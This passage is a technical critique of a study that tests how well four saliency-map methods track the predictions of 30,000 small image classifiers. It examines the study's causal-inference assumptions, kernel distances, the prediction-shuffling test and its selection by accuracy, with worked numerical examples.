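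The loss of magnitude matters for a study that compares maps with predictions. Suppose we double every weight and bias in a network's dense layer. All ten class scores double, and the network becomes more confident. If two classes had scores of 1 and 0 and the rest had negligible probability, the probability of the first would rise from 73 to 88 percent. The raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM maps also double, but normalization removes the change. A hyperparameter that mainly affected confidence could therefore clearly change the predictions without changing the processed maps, even if the explanation method were perfectly faithful.

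Negative values also mean different things in different methods. In Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, a negative value marks evidence against the class. In a plain gradient map, it only means that brightening the pixel would lower the score. The SmoothGrad researchers, whom Fleuret quotes, give the example of a dark ball on a bright background, which has negative gradients, and a white ball on a darker background, which has positive ones. Setting negative values to zero would erase the dark ball, even though the ball is what the network recognized. This should matter little on MNIST, where the digits are always light on black, but house numbers can be dark or light. If Karimi and colleagues kept the library's squared gradients for SmoothGrad, its maps have no negative values and avoid this problem, but they don't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

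Normalizing is still defensible. Networks with large weights produce large gradients, and without a common scale a few of them could dominate an average over thousands of networks. People also usually look at normalized maps, so a study of what users see should probably use them. But the processing may partly explain a weak link between processed maps and predictions. Repeating the comparison with raw, signed maps would show how much of the weakness comes from the processing.

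### The Identity reference

Even a perfect map might not follow every change in a prediction, so a method's score for tracking predictions is hard to interpret without a reference point. Karimi and colleagues therefore added an artificial explanation that they call Identity, which returns the network's prediction. If the network gives a picture a 70 percent probability of being a cat and 30 percent of being a dog, Identity returns those numbers.

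They describe Identity as useless to humans, since a person who asks why the network predicted "cat" learns only that it predicted "cat". But Identity reflects every change in the prediction in full, and no other change, so it has the best possible score for tracking the prediction. This makes it a useful yardstick for the four saliency methods.

Getting closer to Identity does not always make an explanation better, because faithful maps can differ between networks that make the same prediction. An edge detector is the opposite extreme, since hyperparameters cannot affect its output. A good method should clearly do better than an edge detector, but nobody knows how close to Identity it should be.

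### Explanations that the study left out

The four methods are a small sample even of saliency maps. PAIR's library also includes Guided Backpropagation, XRAI, Blur IG and occlusion. Guided Backpropagation would be an interesting addition because the dispute over randomization tests centred on it. However, its rule for negative signals is designed for ReLU units, which half the zoo's networks don't have.

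In their discussion of limitations, Karimi and colleagues name several other kinds of explanation they did not test. One kind, concept-based methods, measures how much a prediction depends on something a person can name, such as stripes. These methods usually need a set of example images for each concept, and many of the zoo's weaker networks may not have learned to recognize any such concept.

Other methods look for influential examples, the training images that contributed most to a prediction. They require knowing which images each network saw. *dnn predict accuracy* lists a column for the share of the training images that each network used, but none that identifies those images. Three quarters of the networks used only part of the data, and for these a researcher would have to reconstruct the selection from the training code.

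Shapley values and surrogate models would be easier to run on the zoo because both can work with a network's outputs alone. A pixel's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score over all the orders in which one could add the pixels to the image. An exact calculation for an MNIST image would involve $2^{784}$ sets of pixels, so practitioners sample the sets or group the pixels into patches. A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the network, often only for inputs close to the one being explained. LIME, a common surrogate method, fits its simple model to randomly altered copies of the input. As with SmoothGrad, this randomness could produce different explanations for two identical networks. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* groups LIME and Shapley values with the saliency methods as feature attribution, since all of them score parts of the input.

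The list also includes recourse, which tells people what they could change to get a different decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have been enough. Recourse makes little sense for a photograph of a house number, so testing it would probably require a new zoo of networks trained on data about people.

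## Measuring what a training choice does to predictions and explanations

Suppose a network in the zoo, trained with SGD, gives a photograph a 60 percent probability of showing a cat. We want to know what the prediction and the saliency map would have been if Unterthiner and colleagues had used Adam and kept everything else the same. This is like asking how a patient would have fared on another drug, and Karimi and colleagues use the statistics of drug trials to answer it.

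Statisticians call the two possible results potential outcomes. Let $Y_{\text{Adam}}(x)$ be the prediction for image $x$ if the network trains with Adam, and $Y_{\text{SGD}}(x)$ the prediction if it trains with SGD. The individual treatment effect is the difference between them:

$$\text{ITE}(x) = Y_{\text{Adam}}(x) - Y_{\text{SGD}}(x).$$

If the Adam version would have given the cat a probability of 0.9, the optimizer's effect on that probability is 0.3. The effect on the explanation is calculated the same way, using two maps instead of two predictions.

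When a patient takes a drug, we can't observe what would have happened without it. *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2018), which developed the statistical tools that Karimi and colleagues adapted, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A zoo has a milder version of the problem. We can run any image through any network, but each configuration has only one optimizer, so the zoo lacks the matching network trained with the other optimizer. Someone could still train that network, whereas a doctor can't recover the patient's missing outcome.

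### Many settings with many values

The zoo varies eight settings at once, so the effect of the optimizer can depend on the other seven. Karimi and colleagues therefore extend the definition to many hyperparameters with many values. In simplified notation, let $h$ and $h'$ be two values of the setting under study, let $r$ be a combination of all the other settings, and let $p(r)$ be the probability of drawing that combination. The average effect for one image is then

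$$\sum_r p(r)\,\big[Y_{h,r}(x) - Y_{h',r}(x)\big].$$

A setting with more than two values has several such comparisons. Three optimizers make three pairs, and five types of initial weights make ten.

A made-up example with two equally common learning rates shows what the average means. The entries are the probabilities that a network gives to "cat" for one picture.

| Optimizer | Low learning rate | High learning rate | Average |
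|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| SGD | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

The optimizer's average effect is 0.3, but its effect is 0.6 at one learning rate and zero at the other. Such averages are a rough summary of the Small CNN Zoo, where accuracy depends mostly on how the settings combine.

The example also shows why the other settings must be independent of the optimizer. Suppose an engineer had used the low learning rate for 90 percent of the Adam networks and the high one for 90 percent of the SGD networks. The averages would have been 0.78 and 0.56, and the apparent effect would have shrunk to 0.22, because the comparison would have mixed the effects of the optimizer and the learning rate.

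### A distance in place of a difference

Subtraction works for a single probability but is awkward for a saliency map. Subtracting one MNIST map from another leaves 784 numbers and no obvious way to tell whether the change is large. Averaging these differences over many networks can also hide a real effect. If using Adam raises a pixel's saliency by 0.5 in half of the networks and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, the average change is zero.

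Karimi and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two outcomes with a kernel, a function that returns the similarity of two objects. In effect, a kernel assigns each object $a$ a point $\phi(a)$ in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Nobody needs to calculate the points, because the squared distance between them follows from the kernel alone:

$$\|\phi(a)-\phi(b)\|^2 = k(a,a) - 2k(a,b) + k(b,b).$$

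For the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the similarity is

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\|a-b\|^2\big),$$

where $\|a-b\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $a$ and $b$, and $\gamma$ is a positive number that sets how quickly similarity falls. An object's similarity to itself is 1, so the squared distance is $2 - 2k(a,b)$, which always lies between 0 and 2.

The two-class predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) differ by 0.3 and −0.3, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.18. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the similarity is $\exp(-0.5 \times 0.18) = \exp(-0.09) \approx 0.914$, and the squared distance is $2 - 2 \times 0.914 \approx 0.17$. The next table applies the same $\gamma$ to other pairs.

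| Pair | Sum of squared differences | Similarity | Squared kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal predictions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.18 | 0.914 | 0.17 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0.368 | 1.26 |
| Two 784-pixel maps that differ by 0.1 at every pixel | 7.84 | 0.020 | 1.96 |

In the last row, a slight change in shading produces a larger distance than two completely opposite predictions because a map has many more entries. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the distance between those two maps would be only 0.15. Raw distances are therefore poor evidence that a hyperparameter affects maps more than predictions, unless $\gamma$ is chosen sensibly for each. It is safer to compare which hyperparameters or images have large effects on both.

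The RBF kernel also doesn't account for how close pixels are to each other in an image. Suppose three maps each show one bright vertical line, in columns 10, 11 and 20. A person would say that the first two nearly agree, but the sum of squared differences is the same for every pair, so the kernel distance is too. If the maps for two networks highlight the same stroke of a digit one pixel apart, the kernel distance between them will be as large as if they had highlighted different strokes.

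### Averaging distances and comparing averages

The distance in the study by Karimi and colleagues compares two single outcomes. The original kernel treatment effect compares two whole groups, as *An Efficient Doubly-Robust Test for the Kernel Treatment Effect* (2023) explains. It averages the points $\phi(Y)$ for each group and measures the distance between the averages. The general formula weights each outcome by the inverse of its probability of treatment. In the zoo, every network had the same one-in-three chance of each optimizer, so ordinary averages are enough:

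$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{Adam}}\phi(Y_i) - \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{SGD}}\phi(Y_j)\Big\|^2,$$

where $n_A$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of networks in the two groups.

This measure can detect effects that a difference in average predictions would miss. Suppose half of the Adam networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, while every SGD network gives it 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the difference in averages is zero. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the distance between the averaged points is about 0.06, which shows that the groups differ. The Adam networks for CIFAR-10 did split in a similar way, into a successful cluster and a failed one.

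Averaging the distances between individual networks gives a different answer. If we pair each Adam network in the example with an SGD network, the average squared distance is about 0.30. If the optimizer instead has no effect and both groups are split between 0.9 and 0.1, random pairs disagree half of the time and the average is about 0.47. The average is higher without an effect because it also includes the spread within each group.

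An average distance between unmatched networks is hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be by chance. A permutation test can estimate this by shuffling the optimizer labels among the networks and repeating the calculation. Matching the pairs on every other setting would remove most of the spread, although differences due to the random seed could remain.

### Why the random draws justify causal claims

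We can treat the difference between two groups as an effect of the optimizer only if the groups are exchangeable. This means that if the SGD networks had been trained with Adam, they would on average have turned out like the actual Adam networks, and vice versa. Groups of hospital patients taking different drugs often aren't exchangeable, because doctors give the stronger drug to sicker patients.

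Karimi and colleagues also assume no unobserved confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of a setting and the outcome. An engineer's skill could be such a factor among networks gathered from the internet. Skilled engineers might prefer Adam and also prepare their images better, and Adam would then appear to cause improvements that came from the preparation.

Both assumptions are easy to defend for the zoo as a whole, because a program drew each setting independently at random. In the causal diagram that Karimi and colleagues use, no arrow points to the hyperparameters, so there is no "backdoor" path connecting them with the maps through a common cause. We can therefore estimate the average effect by comparing the two groups' averages without adjustment.

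Karimi and colleagues call their study observational, but for the full zoo "a reanalysis of a randomized experiment" would therefore be more accurate, and it would support stronger causal claims. "Observational" fits in that they analysed networks someone else had trained and did not assign any settings themselves. However, how the settings were assigned matters more than who assigned them. *An Efficient Doubly-Robust Test* describes an experimental setting as one where the probability of each treatment is known, and Unterthiner and colleagues published those probabilities.

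The cautious label fits better once the analysis selects networks by accuracy, because the settings of the remaining networks are no longer independent. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

### Thin coverage of the settings

To compare values of the four continuous settings, Karimi and colleagues rounded each of them to a short list. One setting has three rounded values and the other three have four each. Together with the three optimizers, five types of initial weights, two activation functions and four shares of the training images, that makes

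$$3 \times 5 \times 2 \times 4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 23{,}040$$

combinations for 30,000 networks, or about 1.3 networks each. This count and the estimates below follow from the published settings and are not results that Karimi and colleagues report.

If every combination were equally likely, about 27 percent would contain no network and 35 percent would contain exactly one. The settings other than the optimizer form 7,680 combinations, and only about 53 percent of these would contain both an Adam network and an SGD network. If rounding makes some combinations likelier than others, the gaps will be larger.

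Even networks that match on all the rounded settings can have trained quite differently. The L2 penalty ranges over a factor of a million but is rounded to at most four values, so at least one value must cover penalties that differ by a factor of 30 or more. Getting pairs that differ in only one setting would require training new networks. Changing one rounded setting at a time to each of its other values would take 21 extra networks for every network in the zoo, or 630,000 for each dataset.

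The estimated effects are therefore averages over the other settings and include few matched pairs. This matters little for average effects. With 10,000 networks for each optimizer, the standard error of the difference between two average probabilities is at most about 0.007, so an effect of a few percentage points would be easy to detect. But having so few networks per combination of settings makes it hard to find out why the optimizer matters for some networks and not for others, since that requires comparisons within particular combinations. The problem is greater among the most accurate networks, because the best 1 percent are about 300 networks, which can cover at most 1.3 percent of the combinations.

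### Should an explanation depend on how the network trained?

A treatment effect shows that a setting changed the map, but not that the change was wrong. Karimi and colleagues say in their introduction that training choices should not influence an explanation, but in their discussion they leave it to the user to decide which influences are acceptable.

The stricter view is hard to maintain. Consider an image with two pixels, both of brightness 1. One network returns the brightness of the left pixel and another returns that of the right pixel, so both return 1. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives all the credit to the left pixel for the first network and to the right pixel for the second, and both maps are exactly right. If the choice of optimizer determined which network training produced, it would change the map greatly but leave this prediction unchanged. A measure that penalizes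 a method when these two effects don't go together would penalize Integrated Gradients here, even though it made no mistake.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, states a more defensible requirement, Implementation Invariance. If two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, an explanation method should give them identical maps. The two networks above agree on one image but not on others, so the rule allows their maps to differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists the rule among the standard axioms.

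The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients obey this rule because they depend only on how the output responds to the input. SmoothGrad does too if both networks receive the same noise. Grad-CAM can break it, as a simple example with the zoo's architecture shows. Suppose one filter in the last convolutional layer has all-zero weights and a positive bias. Its grid then holds the same number everywhere for every image, and it adds a constant to each class score. We could remove that filter's weights from the dense layer and add the constants to the class biases. The network's outputs would stay exactly the same for every image, but its Grad-CAM map would lose the uniform brightness that the filter had contributed. If a hyperparameter caused a difference like this, Karimi and colleagues' objection would be fully justified.

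There is good reason to think that training choices often change the function a network learns, and the optimizer is one of the better-studied choices. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks that had to separate artificial clusters of points. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the best possible boundary. A faithful explanation has to reflect this difference, since a feature's importance can vary along a curved boundary. Adam also generalized better on datasets with misleading correlations, where networks trained with SGD tend to rely on simple cues. The theory covers much simpler networks than those in the zoo, so we can't use it to determine how much of any difference between the zoo's maps is legitimate, but it does make it unreasonable to assume that none of it is.

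Some researchers change the training in order to get different maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) examines adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. The resulting maps are typically sparser and change less when the image changes slightly. However, they can become less stable in another way, changing noticeably under disturbances that leave the prediction unchanged. To counter this, the study adds a step that smooths the network's internal grids. It is reasonable for maps to depend on training, since a network that has learned to ignore small disturbances ought to have different gradients.

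Maps that stay the same when training changes can be more worrying than maps that differ. *Feature salience* (2026) trained image classifiers with watermarks linked to the class, with watermarks balanced across the classes, and with no watermarks. A good explanation method should give watermarks more importance in the first setting, where they help the network identify the class. Every method in the study gave them a high relative importance of about 2 in all three settings. Brightening part of an image also attracted much more importance than darkening it, for every method except Deconvolution. The study concludes that the maps mostly follow whatever stands out in the picture. The measure used by Karimi and colleagues would show hardly any effect of the training setting on such maps, and the strict view would count that as a success.

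Researchers could partly test whether a difference between two maps is legitimate by covering patches of the image one at a time and recording how each network's class scores change. If covering the cat's ear changes the Adam network's scores but not the SGD network's, their maps should differ at the ear. If both networks respond alike to every covered patch and their maps still differ, the explanation method is the more likely cause. The test is imperfect because covering patches can produce unnatural images, but it compares the networks on many versions of the image instead of on a single prediction.

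The more permissive view, that users should decide, makes sense if users have different questions. An engineer who retrains a network to stop it from relying on watermarks needs the map to change when the retraining works. A biologist who uses a classifier to learn which marks on a leaf indicate a disease would be misled by a pattern that appears only in networks trained with the Adam optimizer. She could look for marks that recur in the maps of many accurate networks. The engineer could not use this method, because it might hide the fault in the one network she plans to deploy.

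## What 30,000 networks showed about four saliency methods

Karimi and colleagues concluded that saliency maps follow predictions only loosely. In the abstract of the published version, they call the relationship "far from ideal" and report that the gap to the ideal case grows in higher-performing networks. If that is right, the maps are least informative about the predictions of the networks people are likely to deploy.

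Karimi and colleagues based this conclusion on two analyses. They correlated the effects of training choices on predictions with the effects of those choices on saliency maps, and they shuffled the predictions among the networks to find out how much of a map depends on the prediction it is meant to explain.

### Results for the zoo as a whole

With good and bad networks analysed together, the choice of kernel made little difference. Part of this stability is guaranteed, because the RBF distance between two maps always rises with $\|a-b\|^2$, so changing $\gamma$ cannot change how pairs of maps rank by distance. It can change averages, because a large $\gamma$ squeezes all the big distances together just below 2. The findings still do not depend on one formula, which is reassuring. But any kernel that compares maps pixel by pixel ignores how close two highlighted pixels are in the image, so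 agreement between such kernels cannot show that ignoring this is harmless.

The types of hyperparameter also had similar effects, and none stood out as the main influence on predictions or maps. This fits Unterthiner and colleagues' finding that no single setting accounts for much of a network's accuracy.

A less interesting explanation depends on how the networks were paired. Suppose a setting has two equally common values and accounts for 3 percent of the total variance $V$ of the maps. The average squared distance is then $2.06V$ between two networks with different values and $1.94V$ between two with the same value. For a setting that accounts for half as much variance, the figures are $2.03V$ and $1.97V$. If we compared only the pairs with different values, $2.06V$ and $2.03V$, the two settings would seem to matter about equally, although one accounts for twice as much variance. Nearly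 all of the distance comes from the other settings, in which the paired networks also differ. The same arithmetic applies to kernel distances because they are squared distances between $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(b)$. Since few networks in the zoo match on all their other settings, similar averages are weak evidence of similar effects unless the spread within each group has been subtracted.

### Splitting the networks by accuracy

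The pattern changed once Karimi and colleagues split the networks into the eight accuracy buckets. The buckets differ greatly in size, so effects can be measured more precisely in some than in others. The last column of the table gives the largest possible standard error of the difference between two optimizers' average probabilities for a class, assuming equal numbers of networks per optimizer. These errors are calculated from the bucket sizes and are not figures from the study.

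| Percentile of accuracy | Networks | Networks per optimizer | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four lowest buckets | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1.6 points |
| 80–90 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 points |
| 90–95 | 1,500 | 500 | 3.2 points |
| 95–99 | 1,200 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 99–100 | 300 | 100 | 7.1 points |

The actual errors should be smaller, particularly where the networks mostly agree. The optimizers are also unlikely to be equally common in the top bucket, and the rarest will have fewer than 100 networks.

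Karimi and colleagues drew each network's control group from its own bucket, so they compared a CIFAR-10 network in the top 1 percent only with others in the top 1 percent. Without this restriction, many comparisons between optimizers would have paired a working network with one that had never learned the task, and differences in both predictions and maps would have been unsurprising.

They then correlated the effects on predictions with the effects on maps. The correlation is high if the changes that shift predictions most also shift maps most. Identity, the artificial explanation that copies the prediction, has a correlation of 1 by construction. The highest correlation for the saliency methods was about 0.5.

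If both kinds of effect follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that, of two cases picked at random, the one with the larger effect on the prediction also has the larger effect on the map about two times in three. Guessing would be right half the time. So even the best result, though well above zero, leaves much of the change in the maps unrelated to the change in the predictions.

The trend among the very best networks is less certain, because the study's text and two of its figure captions disagree about it. The top bucket is also the smallest and noisiest. It would be unwise to rely on a rise or fall in the correlation over the last few buckets until someone recalculates it.

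The summary of the results also changed between versions. The abstract of the first version, from December 2022, described an "odd pattern" in which predictions influenced maps more in the lowest-performing networks than in the middling ones, and the influence then declined in the best. The final version, from May 2023, replaced this description with the growing gap to the ideal case. The two accounts are compatible for the best networks, but they don't explain the strong influence in the worst ones, which may result from how the shuffling test works.

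### Shuffling the predictions

A correlation cannot show whether a hyperparameter changes a map by changing the prediction, because a different optimizer, for example, might alter both separately. Karimi and colleagues therefore used a four-step test that broke the link between prediction and map and measured the hyperparameter's remaining effect on the map.

1. Compute each network's map for an image in the usual way, using the network's own prediction. The effect of a hyperparameter on these maps is its total effect.
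2. Shuffle the predictions among the networks, so that each network receives a prediction that another one made.
3. Recompute every map with the network's own weights and the borrowed prediction. A network's hyperparameters no longer determine which prediction its map explains, so any effect that remains is the direct effect.
4. Compare the two. The difference between the total and the direct effect is the part that passes through the prediction.

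In a made-up example, two Adam networks classify a picture as a cat, and two SGD networks classify it as a dog. For simplicity, the example compares only the scores that the maps give to the animal's ear, using ordinary differences instead of kernel distances.

| Networks | Own prediction | Ear's score in the cat map | Ear's score in the dog map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Cat | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| SGD | Dog | 0.6 | 0.2 |

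When the networks' own predictions are explained, the ear's saliency is 0.8 for the Adam networks and 0.2 for the SGD networks, so the total effect of the optimizer is 0.6. Averaged over all possible shuffles of the predictions, the class being explained is "cat" half of the time and "dog" the other half for every network. The ear's average saliency is then 0.6 for the Adam networks and 0.4 for the SGD networks, which leaves a direct effect of 0.2. The other 0.4 of the total effect passed through the prediction.

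The same calculation for three other "explanations" gives a scale for judging this result. For each network, the class-blind method in the table returns the same map for every class.

| Explanation | Total effect | Direct effect | Through the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map above | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Identity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Class-blind method | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Edge detector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

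Shuffling removes identity's whole effect because identity returns whatever prediction it receives. The class-blind method gets zero in the last column because it responds to the network but ignores the prediction. The edge detector also gets zero there because it ignores both the network and the prediction.

Kernel distances make the numbers harder to interpret because Karimi and colleagues measured distances between single outcomes, and the averages include the spread within each group. Suppose there are large groups in which every Adam network is certain of "cat" and every SGD network is certain of "dog". With $\gamma = 0.5$, the squared distance between their predictions is 1.26. After the shuffle, a random Adam network and a random SGD network agree half of the time, so the average falls to 0.63 instead of zero. Identity would then appear to have a direct effect half as large as its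 total effect, although it has none. For this reason, it is better to judge the saliency methods against Identity than to read their scores as percentages of a perfect result.

Karimi and colleagues found that the saliency methods did worse than Identity on this comparison, and that the gap widened as accuracy rose. They compared the result for Grad-CAM with the sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues, which Grad-CAM had passed. However, the sanity check replaces the weights while keeping the explained class the same, whereas the shuffling test replaces only the prediction. The class-blind method in the table could pass the sanity check, because its map depends on the weights, and still get the worst possible score on the shuffling test.

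### How much a different class can change a map

A saliency method uses only the class from a network's prediction, not the ten probabilities. If shuffling the predictions means what it appears to mean, it only makes the four methods explain a different class for some networks. How much this can change a map follows from the zoo's architecture, as derived below, though the derivation is not part of the study.

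In these networks, a class score is a weighted sum of the averages of 16 grids, plus a bias. If $P_k(x)$ is the average of grid $k$ and $w_{ck}$ is its weight for class $c$, the gradient of the score is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{16} w_{ck}\,\frac{\partial P_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a given image, each network has 16 component maps, one per grid, and the gradient map for any class is a weighted sum of them. Changing the class changes only the 16 weights. The same holds for Integrated Gradients, and for SmoothGrad if it averages the gradients without squaring them, because both methods add up gradients. Grad-CAM uses the same weights to sum the grids themselves, then removes negative values.

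Changing the class can therefore change the map a little or a lot. Suppose a network has only two components, one highlighting the ear and the other the tail. If the weights are 1 and 0.5 for "cat" and 0.9 and 0.6 for "dog", both maps highlight the ear and, less strongly, the tail. If the weights are 1 and −1 for "cat" and −1 and 1 for "dog", each map is the negative of the other. After processing removes the negative values, the cat map shows only the ear and the dog map only the tail.

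A hyperparameter, by contrast, can change everything in this formula, because it affects the filters, and with them all 16 components, as well as the mixing weights for every class. Even a method that describes every network perfectly should therefore show a substantial direct effect. The test measures how much the explained class matters to a map compared with everything else that training changes.

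A map that would look almost the same whether a network answered "cat" or "dog" does little to explain why it chose one over the other. A weak result on this test shows that the maps are not very specific to a class, but they may still represent the network accurately.

### Selecting networks by their accuracy

The claim about better networks depends on comparing the accuracy buckets. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that selecting networks by accuracy makes the networks' settings depend on one another. The invented numbers below show how much a setting's effect within a bucket can differ from its ordinary effect.

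Suppose the ear's score in a map depends only on the learning rate, and that networks trained with SGD fail at the low rate.

| Optimizer | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Works, ear's score 0.2 | Works, ear's score 0.6 |
| SGD | Fails, ear's score 0.2 | Works, ear's score 0.6 |

When all four groups are equally common, both optimizers average 0.4, so the optimizer correctly appears to have no effect. Among the networks that work, Adam still averages 0.4, but SGD averages 0.6 because only its networks with the high learning rate remain. The optimizer now wrongly appears to change the map by 0.2.

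This objection seriously weakens statements about particular hyperparameters within a bucket, but it weakens the claim that maps follow predictions poorly less. Suppose the learning rate also affects the prediction, so that the networks give "cat" a probability of 0.5 at the low rate and 0.9 at the high one. Among the working networks, Adam then averages 0.7 and SGD 0.9. The selection has created a false effect of the optimizer on both the predictions and the maps, which raises the correlation between them. A low correlation is therefore hard to explain by Berkson's paradox alone.

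Selecting networks by accuracy also creates a more awkward problem for the shuffling test. Accuracy is calculated from predictions, so when all the networks in a bucket have nearly the same accuracy, a hyperparameter has less room to change the predictions. This reduces the part of the effect that the test is meant to measure, and does so much more in some buckets than in others. On MNIST, accuracy varies by 38 percentage points in the 40th to 60th percentile bucket but by only about one point in the top bucket. On SVHN, it varies by 0.1 points in that middle bucket and by 13 points in the top one.

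If narrow buckets cause the weak link between predictions and maps, the link should be weakest at the highest accuracies for MNIST and at middle accuracies for SVHN. If it instead weakens steadily as accuracy rises on both datasets, bucket width is not the main reason.

### When predictions vary less

A correlation can fall even if the relationship behind it stays exactly the same. Suppose the effect on a map equals $b$ times the effect on the prediction, plus unrelated variation with standard deviation $\tau$. If the effects on predictions have standard deviation $s$, the correlation is

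$$r = \frac{b\,s}{\sqrt{b^2s^2 + \tau^2}}.$$

Let the correlation be 0.5 in one bucket. Now let the effects on predictions vary less in another bucket, with $b$ and $\tau$ unchanged.

| Spread of the effects on predictions | Correlation | Gap to Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| A quarter | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The maps respond equally strongly to the predictions in all three rows, yet the gap to Identity grows from 0.50 to 0.86. Identity stays at 1 because it has no unrelated variation. On MNIST, where the best networks give nearly the same answers, we would expect the gap to widen even if the maps responded just as strongly. Reporting the slope $b$ alongside the correlation would show whether the maps respond less in better networks.

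The small size of the top bucket can lower the correlation further. If researchers estimate an effect by averaging over the networks in a bucket, a bucket of 300 has about 20 times as much error variance as a bucket of 6,000. If the true correlation is 0.5 everywhere and random error makes up 5 percent of the variance of the estimated effects in the large bucket, the measured correlation there is about 0.48. In the small bucket, error makes up just over half of the variance, and the measured correlation drops to about 0.24. Identity is again unaffected, because any error in the effect on the prediction appears unchanged in the copy. Researchers could check for this problem by drawing 300 networks at random from each of the eight buckets and repeating the analysis.

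The objection changes if the gap is measured in effect sizes. Identity's effect then equals the effect on the predictions, so the gap can only become wide if the predictions differ a lot. They may well differ more among better networks on the harder datasets. Networks that have learned nothing may all give each of the ten classes a probability of about 10 percent, and so make almost the same predictions, while networks that have learned something can confidently disagree. Growing confidence would raise Identity's score, but the processed maps could not reflect it because normalization removes the overall size of the values.

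Dividing the part of the effect that passes through the prediction by the total effect would put every method on a common scale. In the ear example, that share is 67 percent for the saliency map and 100 percent for Identity.

### When the networks agree on the class

The most damaging objection is that the shuffle can reveal an influence of the prediction only on images where the networks disagree. If two networks predict the same class, exchanging their predictions does not change the class that either map explains. Each recomputed map is identical to the original, apart from the random noise in SmoothGrad, and the total and direct effects are the same for that pair.

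Accurate networks have few such images. Two networks with 97 percent accuracy on MNIST can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 6 percent of the images. For two networks with accuracy $a$, the limit is $2(1-a)$, as long as $a$ is at least one half. The table gives this limit for networks at about the lower edge of the top bucket for each dataset. The last column estimates how often two such networks would disagree if their errors were independent and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine classes. Real networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, so they probably disagree less often.

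| Dataset | Accuracy | Most they can disagree | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 6% | 6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 85% | 30% | 28% |
| SVHN | 65% | 70% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 96% | 70% |

For MNIST, shuffling predictions within the top bucket leaves at least 94 percent of the maps unchanged between any two networks whose predictions are swapped. So a saliency method could be extremely sensitive to the class and still show almost no difference between total and direct effects.

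The same reasoning could account for the odd pattern in the first version of the study. Many of the worst MNIST networks probably give the same answer for every image. If those answers are spread evenly over the ten digits, two such networks would disagree 90 percent of the time. If errors are independent, two networks with 54 percent accuracy, in the middle of the range, would disagree on about 68 percent of the images, and two in the top bucket on about 6 percent. The shuffle would therefore change the explained class most often in the worst networks, less often in the middling ones and rarely in the best. Predictions would then appear to influence maps less as accuracy rises, even if every network's maps were equally sensitive to the class.

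SVHN again provides a check. In the bucket where nearly all the networks predict the most common digit, shuffling should change almost nothing, so the measured influence should be close to zero. It should then rise as the networks start to distinguish the digits and to disagree. Because disagreement on SVHN increases from the middle of the accuracy range upwards, a decline in influence with accuracy on SVHN would be much stronger evidence for Karimi and colleagues' conclusion than a decline on MNIST.

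This objection assumes that the shuffle swaps predictions only between networks in the same bucket. If it swaps them across the whole zoo, an accurate network will often receive the prediction of a network that failed, and many more of the predicted classes will change. But then the recomputed map may explain why a picture of a 3 is a 7, even though the network gave 7 a probability of almost zero. The difference between the total and the direct effect would depend on maps that no user would ask for.

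Identity also has an advantage in the comparison because it returns all ten probabilities. Its output differs slightly even when two networks predict the same class, one with 99 percent confidence and the other with 95 percent. A saliency method receives only the class and cannot respond to that difference. A fairer comparison would use a version of Identity that returns only the predicted class. If the four methods came much closer to this version than to the original, much of the reported gap would come from information they never received.

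A better test for accurate networks would assign the classes deliberately instead of using the shuffle, so that the result would not depend on how often the networks disagree. Researchers could compute each network's map for all ten classes of every image, then measure how much the maps vary between classes and how much they vary between networks. With the plain gradient, 300 networks and 1,000 images would take three million backward passes, about as many as running 100 images through each of the 30,000 networks once.

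### How far the results can be trusted

The finding least affected by these objections is that, in a very large population of small networks, changes in saliency maps corresponded only partly to changes in predictions, with correlations of about 0.5 at most. Limited range and sampling error may have lowered some of those correlations, especially in the top bucket. But on three of the four datasets, the large buckets in the middle of the range have thousands of networks and plenty of disagreement, so the error there would have to be much larger to hide a strong relationship.

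The claim that the relationship weakens in better networks is much less certain. On MNIST, the gap could widen because the predictions vary less, the bucket is smaller or the networks disagree less often, without any change in how the maps work. The best CIFAR-10 networks do disagree often, which avoids the last problem, but their accuracy is at most 57 percent, so they are hardly "likely to be deployed".

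No published study appears to have repeated the analysis on another zoo. The MNIST grid of Schürholt and colleagues would suit a repeat because its 256 combinations of settings form 128 pairs that differ only in the optimizer. A researcher could keep only the pairs in which both optimizers produced accurate networks. Both sides of every comparison would then have the same learning rate, so selecting for accuracy could no longer make a difference in learning rates look like an effect of the optimizer.

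## Random seeds and the variation they cause

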